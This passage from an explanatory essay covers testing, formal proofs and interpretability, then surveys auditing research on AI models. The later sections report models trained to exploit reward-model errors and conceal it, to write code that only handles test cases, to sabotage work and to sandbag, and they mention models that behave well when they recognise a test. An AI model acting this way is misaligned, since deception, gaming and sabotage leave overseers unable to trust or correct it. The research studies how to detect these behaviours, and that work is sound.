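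The comparison with Volkswagen holds only in part. Investigators knew what the cars' software did and could measure the same car with the controls on and off. For AI models, the published figures mostly show that recognising a test and behaving well occur together. To find out whether one causes the other, researchers would need to change whether a model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

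### Two networks that draw the same skull

Output tests cannot distinguish two systems that give the same output for every possible input. The systems can still differ internally, and that difference can matter once someone modifies them.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied two such systems in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Both are small neural networks that draw a picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each neuron inside the network also produces a number for every pixel, so researchers can draw those numbers as a picture too and see how the network builds up the skull layer by layer.

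The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site produced the next generation by randomly altering the networks behind them. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Its ancestors were symmetrical shapes, and later something like a face, long before any of them resembled a skull.

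For the second network, Kumar and colleagues took the same arrangement of neurons, gave it new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull. They used *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard method for training AI models, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. Its picture is effectively identical to the first network's.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows the two sides as symmetrical, and the network draws each side by separate means. Its neurons contain a patchwork of fine patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

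Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture at each value. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. They chose the published examples to show both networks at their best while remaining representative, and they released the complete set. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, in case the trained network had similar structure spread across several weights, but its pictures were still distorted.

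Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network encodes one fact, such as the shape of an eye socket, several times, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code.

Copied code can pass every test until somebody updates one copy and forgets the other. Separate code for each case also handles new combinations badly, as happened with the SpecBench database. When a program reuses a single mechanism, there is therefore more reason to expect correct results in untested cases, and an inspector can look for that reuse directly.

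The skull experiment supports the narrower claim that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal structures, which respond differently when the weights are changed. The weight changes do not show whether the tangled network would also be slower to learn a new face or worse at generalizing. That network is not defective if its only purpose is to produce this one picture.

The comparison may also be biased in Picbreeder's favour. Its visitors kept choosing among altered copies, so a network whose alterations still looked interesting was more likely to have descendants. Generations of such choices would favour networks that vary in an orderly way. In an earlier experiment consistent with this, researchers used Picbreeder's type of algorithm to reproduce a fixed target picture, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks were larger and more cluttered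 than the originals, which suggests that pursuing a fixed target may matter more than the particular training method.

The idea that large language models are fractured in this way is a hypothesis, and Kumar and colleagues describe some behaviour that would fit it. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 always counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly as 9 items, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. A later image generator could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. A single general method for counting or for adding thumbs should not depend on such details, although gaps in the training data could also produce these mistakes.

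GPT-4 no longer makes the counting error, but we cannot tell from its answers alone whether it has acquired one method that works for everything or just enough separate methods to cover the cases people try. Kumar and colleagues suggest training the small networks on two skulls, then four, then eight and more, to see whether the networks ever represent the symmetry internally or only produce better pictures.

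## Reading and proving programs

Anyone with an ordinary program's source code can check whether it has one general method or many special cases, without having to guess from its answers. The "compiler" that Codex built for SpecBench was mostly a table of stored outputs, which a reader would notice at once. In Microsoft's experiment, the researchers read the code and found that some demos bypassed the library.

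A reader can also consider cases that nobody has run, by reasoning about every value a variable might take instead of the one value a test gives it. This reasoning can be wrong, though, and methods of examining code differ mainly in how they guard against mistakes.

### Human review and static analysis

In *code review*, programmers read code that someone else wrote. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers look for faults in small programs by reading the code, by black-box testing, and by writing tests to cover the code. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and found them faster. Reading was best for faults in how parts of a program pass data to each other, and black-box testing was best for faults in the order of a program's steps. Reading had a smaller advantage, or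 none, among the 42 advanced students who also took part.

Many of the problems that reviewers find would never make a test fail. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 code review findings. About 75% were problems that didn't affect the program's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests for the same reason. Reviewers also miss serious defects, such as the FFmpeg defect that survived 16 years of review.

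*Static analysis* means checking code automatically without running it. A tool could work out, for example, that `low` and `high` in Java's binary search can each be as large as 2,147,483,646, so their sum may not fit in an `int`. Unless it can find tighter limits, it will raise the same alarm about many additions that never overflow. Other tools report only patterns that have caused trouble before. SpotBugs, a checker for Java, has a rule for averages computed this way, but someone had to notice the problem before anyone could write the rule. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no tool can always reach an answer without missing any defects or raising any false alarms.

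Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran SpotBugs and two other static checkers on 594 real bugs in Java programs. Together the three tools found 27 (4.5%). Many of the missed bugs were mistakes about what one particular program should do and fit no general pattern. The sample is a little unfair to static analysis, because it includes only bugs that a test had exposed. Still, a clean report from such a tool is weak evidence that a program is correct.

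### Code reading by AI models

AI models can look for mistakes that fit no known pattern, and they can read far more code than human reviewers. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep is an AI system that reviews each day's new code and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

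From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37. About 25% of the bugs were found by both. Counting this way tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60%. By either estimate, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two, so Groß recommends using both.

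BigSleep's test cases are important because a model's report of a bug may be mistaken, and a crash confirms that the bug is real. Other bugs cause no crash. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns *logic bugs*, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should work, usually without any failure that an automatic tool would detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), one of the two best methods was plain code review. In the other, the model tried to argue that the program was correct, and each place where the argument failed was a possible bug.

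Anthropic used Claude in this way on the compiler for Rust, a programming language in which ordinary code should never be able to use invalid memory. Claude tried to show this and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it, because of a bug that had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

### A proof that covers every input

A *formal proof* is an argument that a program meets its specification, written so precisely that a computer can check every step. The specification usually consists of a *precondition*, which must be true before the program runs, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it finishes. For binary search, the precondition is that the array is sorted. The postcondition is that the program has either returned a position that holds the value being searched for or correctly reported that the value is missing.

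The proof follows the bracket between `low` and `high`:

1. At the start, the bracket is the whole array, so if the value is anywhere, it is in the bracket.
2. Each round keeps this true. If the middle element is too small, so is everything to its left, because the array is sorted. The program can therefore move `low` past the middle without losing the value. The same reasoning applies to `high` if the middle element is too large.
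3. Each round removes at least the middle position from the bracket, so the search must end.
4. It ends when the program finds the value or the bracket is empty. If the bracket is empty, the value is not in the array.

This argument does not mention any particular array, so it covers all of them. But it assumes that the midpoint is always inside the bracket. Here is that claim in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs:

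```
theorem midpoint (low high : Int) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by
  omega
```

The first line contains the precondition that `low` is no greater than `high`. The second contains the postcondition that the midpoint is at least `low` and (∧) at most `high`. The postcondition holds because the sum of `low` and `high` is at least twice `low` and at most twice `high`, so half of it lies between them. `omega` calls a procedure that finds proofs of such inequalities. Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks proofs, then confirms each step.

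The theorem is true, but Java's midpoint line was still defective. In Lean, `Int` means a whole number of any size. For Java's 32-bit integers the same claim is false, because the midpoint is negative when `low` is 1,065,625,000 and `high` is 1,099,999,999. A programmer who tried to prove the 32-bit version would fail until they changed the line or added a precondition that `low + high` is at most 2,147,483,647. Bentley's published proof treated the variables as unbounded whole numbers. He had not checked it by computer, but a computer would have accepted it, as it accepts the theorem above.

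A failed proof can therefore be a good way to find a defect. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions into Lean from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, and prove theorems about the copies. The agents have completed 4,071 functions, and the work has produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang explain that anyone writing a proof has to state what a function does in every odd case, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching it.

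The software company Category Labs had a similar experience with its C++ code. According to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), AI models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when the company asked for proofs.

### Programs that pass the tests but have no proof

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that AI coding benchmarks should require proofs, because no number of extra tests can close the gap between passing and being correct. They accept that better tests can fix the weaknesses found so far, but their main argument is mathematical. Any finite suite leaves some inputs untried, and no algorithm can decide certain properties for every program, such as whether it always finishes.

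A proof avoids both limits because it concerns one program, and the computer only has to check an argument that somebody has already found. The second limit still restricts the search for proofs, since no algorithm can find one for every correct program. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a proof checker should never accept an incorrect program, even if it rejects some correct ones.

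To measure the gap, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 small programming tasks in Lean, 189 from the Verina benchmark and 153 from VeriBench. Each task had a precondition, a postcondition and a set of tests. The model wrote a program, with up to three retries if Lean rejected the code. If the program passed the tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model had 50 more to prove the program incorrect by finding a permitted input that gives a wrong result.

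| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, proved correct | 29 (15.3%) | 35 (18.5%) | 1 (0.7%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Passed the tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 (59.8%) | 101 (53.4%) | 59 (38.6%) | 43 (28.1%) |
| Failed the tests | 10 (5.3%) | 8 (4.2%) | 61 (39.9%) | 52 (34.0%) |
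| Never reached the tests | 37 (19.6%) | 45 (23.8%) | 32 (20.9%) | 57 (37.3%) |

In total, 382 programs passed their tests. The models proved 66 of them correct and none wrong, so the experiment confirmed no false passes and left 316 programs without a verdict. Amrollahi and colleagues say the experiment measures missing evidence, not the error rate of the tests. They accept that most of the 316 programs are probably correct, and every one they inspected was correct. Proving a program wrong can also be harder than proving it right, because the model first has to find an input on which the program fails.

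Failure to find a proof is weak evidence that a program is wrong if the model also fails to prove most correct programs. On Verina, Claude proved about a fifth of the programs that had passed. If nearly all of them were correct, Claude could prove only about a fifth of correct programs, and by Bayes' theorem a failure to find a proof multiplies the odds that a program is wrong by 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. With a model that could prove 95% of correct programs, the same failure would multiply the odds by 20 and would be a good reason to look for a defect.

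Amrollahi and colleagues also wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench. In each case, the faulty code had passed the project's tests, but the specification rejects it and accepts the developer's fix. One bug was in a SymPy function that lists the *derangements* of a list, meaning the rearrangements in which every element changes place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so the bug appears only when the list is unsorted. For example, the function accepted [1, 0] as a derangement of itself.

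These cases are weaker evidence for proofs than they may seem. The researchers knew about each bug before they wrote the specification, and a tester with the same knowledge could have exposed the SymPy bug with one unsorted list. The specifications have a median length of 28 lines and describe only the property that each bug violated. For example, the one for derangements would accept a function that rejects every candidate. The researchers chose the six cases for clarity from about 20 attempts, some of which relied on assumptions that did not hold in the rest of the project. The cases do show that a short specification can cover every list, including the unsorted ones that the project's testers had not tried.

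### How far AI proof-writing has advanced

The low proof rates in this experiment, 15% to 19% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, are already out of date, because both models are now several generations old. When Verina appeared in 2025, the best model completed proofs for 3.6% of tasks with one attempt each, according to the LessWrong post *may june 2025 progress in guaranteed safe ai*. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 had 50 attempts and were working on their own programs.

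Before AI models could help, proofs took too much work for most software. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Langley points out that once a theorem is stated correctly, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as one exists. This suits AI models because the proof checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again.

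In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> if n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

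OpenAI used Lean to verify its 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This took 17 hours, whereas *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800. The estimate assumes that a textbook page takes 40 hours and a research page takes 20 times as long. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even a factor of 2 would give 13,280 hours.

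### From fuzz tests to theorems

AI models can now also prove properties of widely used software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the proofs concern the compiled code that the processor runs, so a compiler mistake cannot undermine them.

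The project started from existing fuzz tests. For an image library, for example, a fuzz test is a small program that passes each of the fuzzer's files to the library. Claude proved that this program cannot crash on any file under 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup>. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these programs and took a few weeks. The proofs also rule out memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers have written into the code. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs.

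The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only the parts of a library that the small programs use.
- It assumes a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory.
- It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that is much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers.
- It relies on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and the real ones could behave differently.
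- If Claude had to repair a bug first, the proof covers only the repaired version.

Work on the third limit has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes the proof is the first of its kind.

A proof like Claude's does not depend on choosing the right inputs. If somebody proved the same theorem for FFmpeg's video decoder, the proof would have to cover a frame with 65,535 slices, as long as the file was small enough, even though no fuzzer had ever produced one. But a decoder could get every colour wrong and still satisfy the theorem, just as it could pass the fuzz test.

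### Bugs in verified systems

Trust in a proof depends on the checker that accepted it. In August 2026, Lean's developers dealt with bugs in its kernel that could have let it accept an invalid proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that users can now check the same proof with several independent kernels. One of these has a correctness proof, though that proof relies on the official kernel and on standard assumptions about set theory. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked.

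CompCert is a C compiler with a formal proof that it translates programs correctly. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proof takes eight times as many lines as the compiler. A more serious problem than its length is that the proof may leave out something about the real system.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. In the other compilers, they found many errors in the middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster. After about six years of processor time, they had found none in the corresponding part of CompCert, which the proof covers.

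They did find errors in CompCert that its proof did not address. Some were in the first stage, which the proof did not cover at the time. In another case, the compiler produced an instruction with a number too large for the 16 bits available. The formal description of the processor did not include this limit, so the proof could not account for it. Bentley's proof of binary search had also left out a limit on the size of numbers.

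*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, each of which coordinates several computers. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for instance because the proof made false assumptions about files or the network. The researchers then built tests for these boundaries that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

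AI models have not removed this problem. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Claude helped test a program that had been proved correct in Lean by running it 105 million times. The program's own code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

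The statement of a theorem can also differ from what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It looks right but is false, because it uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof will succeed. For example, if the postcondition of a search program is only that any position it returns holds the right value, a program that always reports the value missing satisfies it.

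The Xena post responded to the 722 AI-written mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a less general result from the same paper. The claim that Lean has checked a proof also means little until somebody else repeats the check. Repeating it for Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

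Amrollahi and colleagues argue that specifications are easier to review than tests. A specification states exactly what the program must do, while a reader of a test suite has to infer the general rule from examples. The argument is convincing for their 28-line specifications, but some formal statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence for the definitions is that the proof succeeded, since a random mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

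As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in choosing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. One way to check a model is to test it. Before trying to prove anything about a CPython function, Andrews and Zhang's agents ran their Lean copy and the real function on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A theorem about the copy holds for every input, but the evidence that the copy matches Python covers only the inputs tested.

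## Looking inside neural networks

Source code has named variables, separate functions and often comments, because people have to read it. A neural network has none of these. Training sets its weights automatically, and nothing records what each one is for. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. A reviewer who looked at one weight a second would need more than 2,000 years and would learn little, because the effect of each weight depends on many others. It is also hard to prove that a network behaves correctly, because a proof needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for an honest or harmless answer.

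Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of how networks produce their outputs, therefore usually start from *activations*, the numbers that neurons produce as the network processes a particular input. For years, many of them thought that neurons were too tangled to interpret one by one. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that such mixing came mostly from flaws in early network designs and from weak tools, and that most neurons in newer models are understandable. Even if this is right, activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, so researchers still have to choose inputs, as testers do.

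### Tools for reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for false statements, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The formula can be as simple as a weighted sum. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

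A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very large collection. Researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for. People, or another AI model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. These labels are interpretations and can be wrong.

*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers might record the difference between a model's activations in honest and dishonest answers, add that difference to its activations as it answers a new question, and see how the answer changes. Like ablation, steering tests whether the behaviour depends on a particular internal feature.

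Other tools describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes another method, which starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. This training doesn't directly reward texts for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. They used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, which a search of its written reasoning would have missed.

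### How much access an auditor needs

An *audit* is a systematic examination of a system against set criteria, often by outsiders. AI companies have mostly limited outside auditors to sending queries and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, and permission to train it further. The paper also describes *outside-the-box* access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

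Gradients make it easier to find inputs on which a model fails. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input, or to the activations, would affect the output, so a program can follow it towards a failure. An auditor who can only query the model has to estimate this by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 were first found by gradient search on an open model and then also worked on the closed one.

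Further training can reveal abilities that a model has but does not normally show. Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and training on a few examples can bring it back. An auditor who is only allowed to send queries could conclude that the ability is absent, which would be a serious mistake if somebody later obtained the weights.

The argument for interpretability is more speculative. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Queries can show only that it did not pander in the conversations the auditor tried. Casper and colleagues suggest that there would be much stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. But one classifier's failure does not show that every classifier would fail. A model that can answer questions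 about what the user has just said must also hold that information somewhere, so the auditor would usually find it. The auditor would then have to work out whether the model uses it to pander.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that query access is the minimum any auditor should have, and that it has advantages of its own. Evidence from queries can be clearly attributed to the system. If a hiring model gives two identical applicants different scores after the auditor changes only the sex on the form, the model produced that difference, whereas lopsided training data shows only that the model might produce one. The same audit also works on different kinds of model and needn't change when the developer changes the training method. It costs less than other kinds of audit, can cover hypothetical cases before release, and does not expose trade secrets.

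Cen and Alur accept that query access is not always enough, because it cannot show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues think that developers can limit the risk of leaks by letting auditors work on site or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. The two papers are therefore compatible on most points. Neither paper measured how many flaws auditors find with each kind of access.

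### A hidden objective and four teams

An *auditing game* uses the method of mutation testing to measure this. One team plants a flaw in a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

Companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgements. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. They trained Claude on fictional documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt. The planted flaw was therefore a general tendency to do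 whatever reward models supposedly favour. They also trained the model not to reveal this tendency when asked.

Four teams investigated. To succeed, a team had to trace an odd behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and list more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Time taken | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
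| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Queries, then a keyword search of the data | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Not found | Over 14 hours | Over 70 |

Team 1's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them concerned errors in reward models, and the texts associated with it included the fictional documents. The fictional documents made up only about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main training file.

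Team 3 found the same documents without looking inside the model. It used *prefilling*, writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. The team began answers with a private note about what not to mention, and noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study among hundreds of continuations. It was about to search the data for those terms when a search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the documents.

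The table does not establish that white-box access made the difference, because Team 3 had the weights and never used them. Teams 3 and 4 both relied on queries, and of the two only Team 3, which could also search the training data, succeeded. No team had the weights without the data, so the game did not test what the weights alone would have contributed. The teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4 consisted of people from outside Anthropic.

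Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 could have solved the game by searching the data by meaning instead of using the feature, although sparse autoencoders did better on some other prompts. They also warn that the game may have been unrealistically easy for anyone with the data, because a few documents stated the secret outright. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since tested their tool in an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with the tool outperformed agents with other tools, and could succeed even without the training data.

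### AuditBench

A game with four human teams is too small to compare many tools, and the teams cannot play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was writing code that handles only the test cases and presenting it as a full solution. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents. All then received weaker or stronger training not to admit to it.

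The agent, a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside a chat (with a helper) | 58.0% |
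| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message (with a helper) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (with a helper) | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. The three best tools were all black-box tools that used this helper. Five white-box tools, including steering, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with the white-box tools than without them.

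These results compare particular tools, not the value of the information inside a model. Without the helper, the black-box tools were no better than chatting, so most of their advantage came from the helper. Text completion also suited the way the flaws had been planted. It asks a model to continue a document, and it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. Among models trained on conversations with stronger concealment, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

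The agent sometimes failed to use relevant evidence. In a model that wrote code only for the test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty often made a model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A white-box tool clearly helped in another case, where the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Using text completion with the helper, it found the scepticism in 15 of 16. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might gain more from every tool, so the ranking could change.

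### An audit of stroke models

An audit of much smaller models achieved the best result so far using queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (November 2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They kept these as clean models and made 24 more, each with one planted flaw. Some underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay.

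GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could choose any inputs and run calculations on the predictions, but it could not see the model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and it found the flaw in 23 of them. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

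The conditions favoured the auditor. Most of the planted flaws were large. In the first group, for example, a patient with a true risk of 50% would get a prediction of about 27%, and each such flaw affected 6% to 13% of patients. The prompt also listed the three kinds of problem to look for, though it did not mention that anybody had planted one. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but it had the added advantage of a list of established risk factors.

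GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, and 164 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Even on the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. By Bayes' theorem, a run that lists a problem can therefore multiply the odds that somebody planted a flaw by at most 1 / 0.875, or 1.14. The order of the list was more informative, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. Liu and Yang recommend that a program check every report against the model before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

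Access to the weights added little, but the comparison covered only two clean neural networks. The auditor had to write a formula that reproduced each network's predictions, and its average score was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nobody tested whether weights help to find a planted flaw. The result is also hard to extend to language models, because a function that turns 25 clinical facts into a number is small enough to map by querying, unlike a chatbot that accepts any text.

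### Saboteurs and deliberate underperformance

Anthropic has also tested the audits it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of Claude trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor, working with an AI agent that had tested each model in about 2,100 conversations, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared in the averages because the harmless models also behaved erratically. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the test shows that the audit works in an easy case.

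*Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game at the UK's AI Security Institute in which queries did much worse. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's ability in a test. The institute's red team trained five models, some to underperform and some as decoys, and a blue team tried ten methods of telling them apart. Black-box methods had very little success because the underperforming models closely imitated weaker ones. Probes did better at first but became unreliable once the red team gave the models distracting habits. Training an underperforming model on a single correct example from the test always restored its full performance. However, this training also improved the decoys, so it was more reliable for removing underperformance than for detecting it.

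The AuditBench agent could sometimes see a model's hidden behaviour in its ordinary answers, and sabotage in code is visible to anyone who reads the code. A model that deliberately underperforms gives the same wrong answers as a weak one, so its outputs contain much less evidence of this. In principle, white-box access has its clearest advantage here, although the most effective method in the institute's game changed the weights rather than reading them.

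### Planted and natural flaws

All these games rely on the assumption that tools that find planted flaws will also find natural ones. Mutation testing relies on the same assumption about small artificial errors, which do not match every real fault. The assumption may be weaker for neural networks, because researchers plant a flaw through brief training on one subject, which tends to leave conspicuous traces. For example, a model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word in its activations even when it has not come up in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts unrelated to the conversation.

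Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that picks a random number:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

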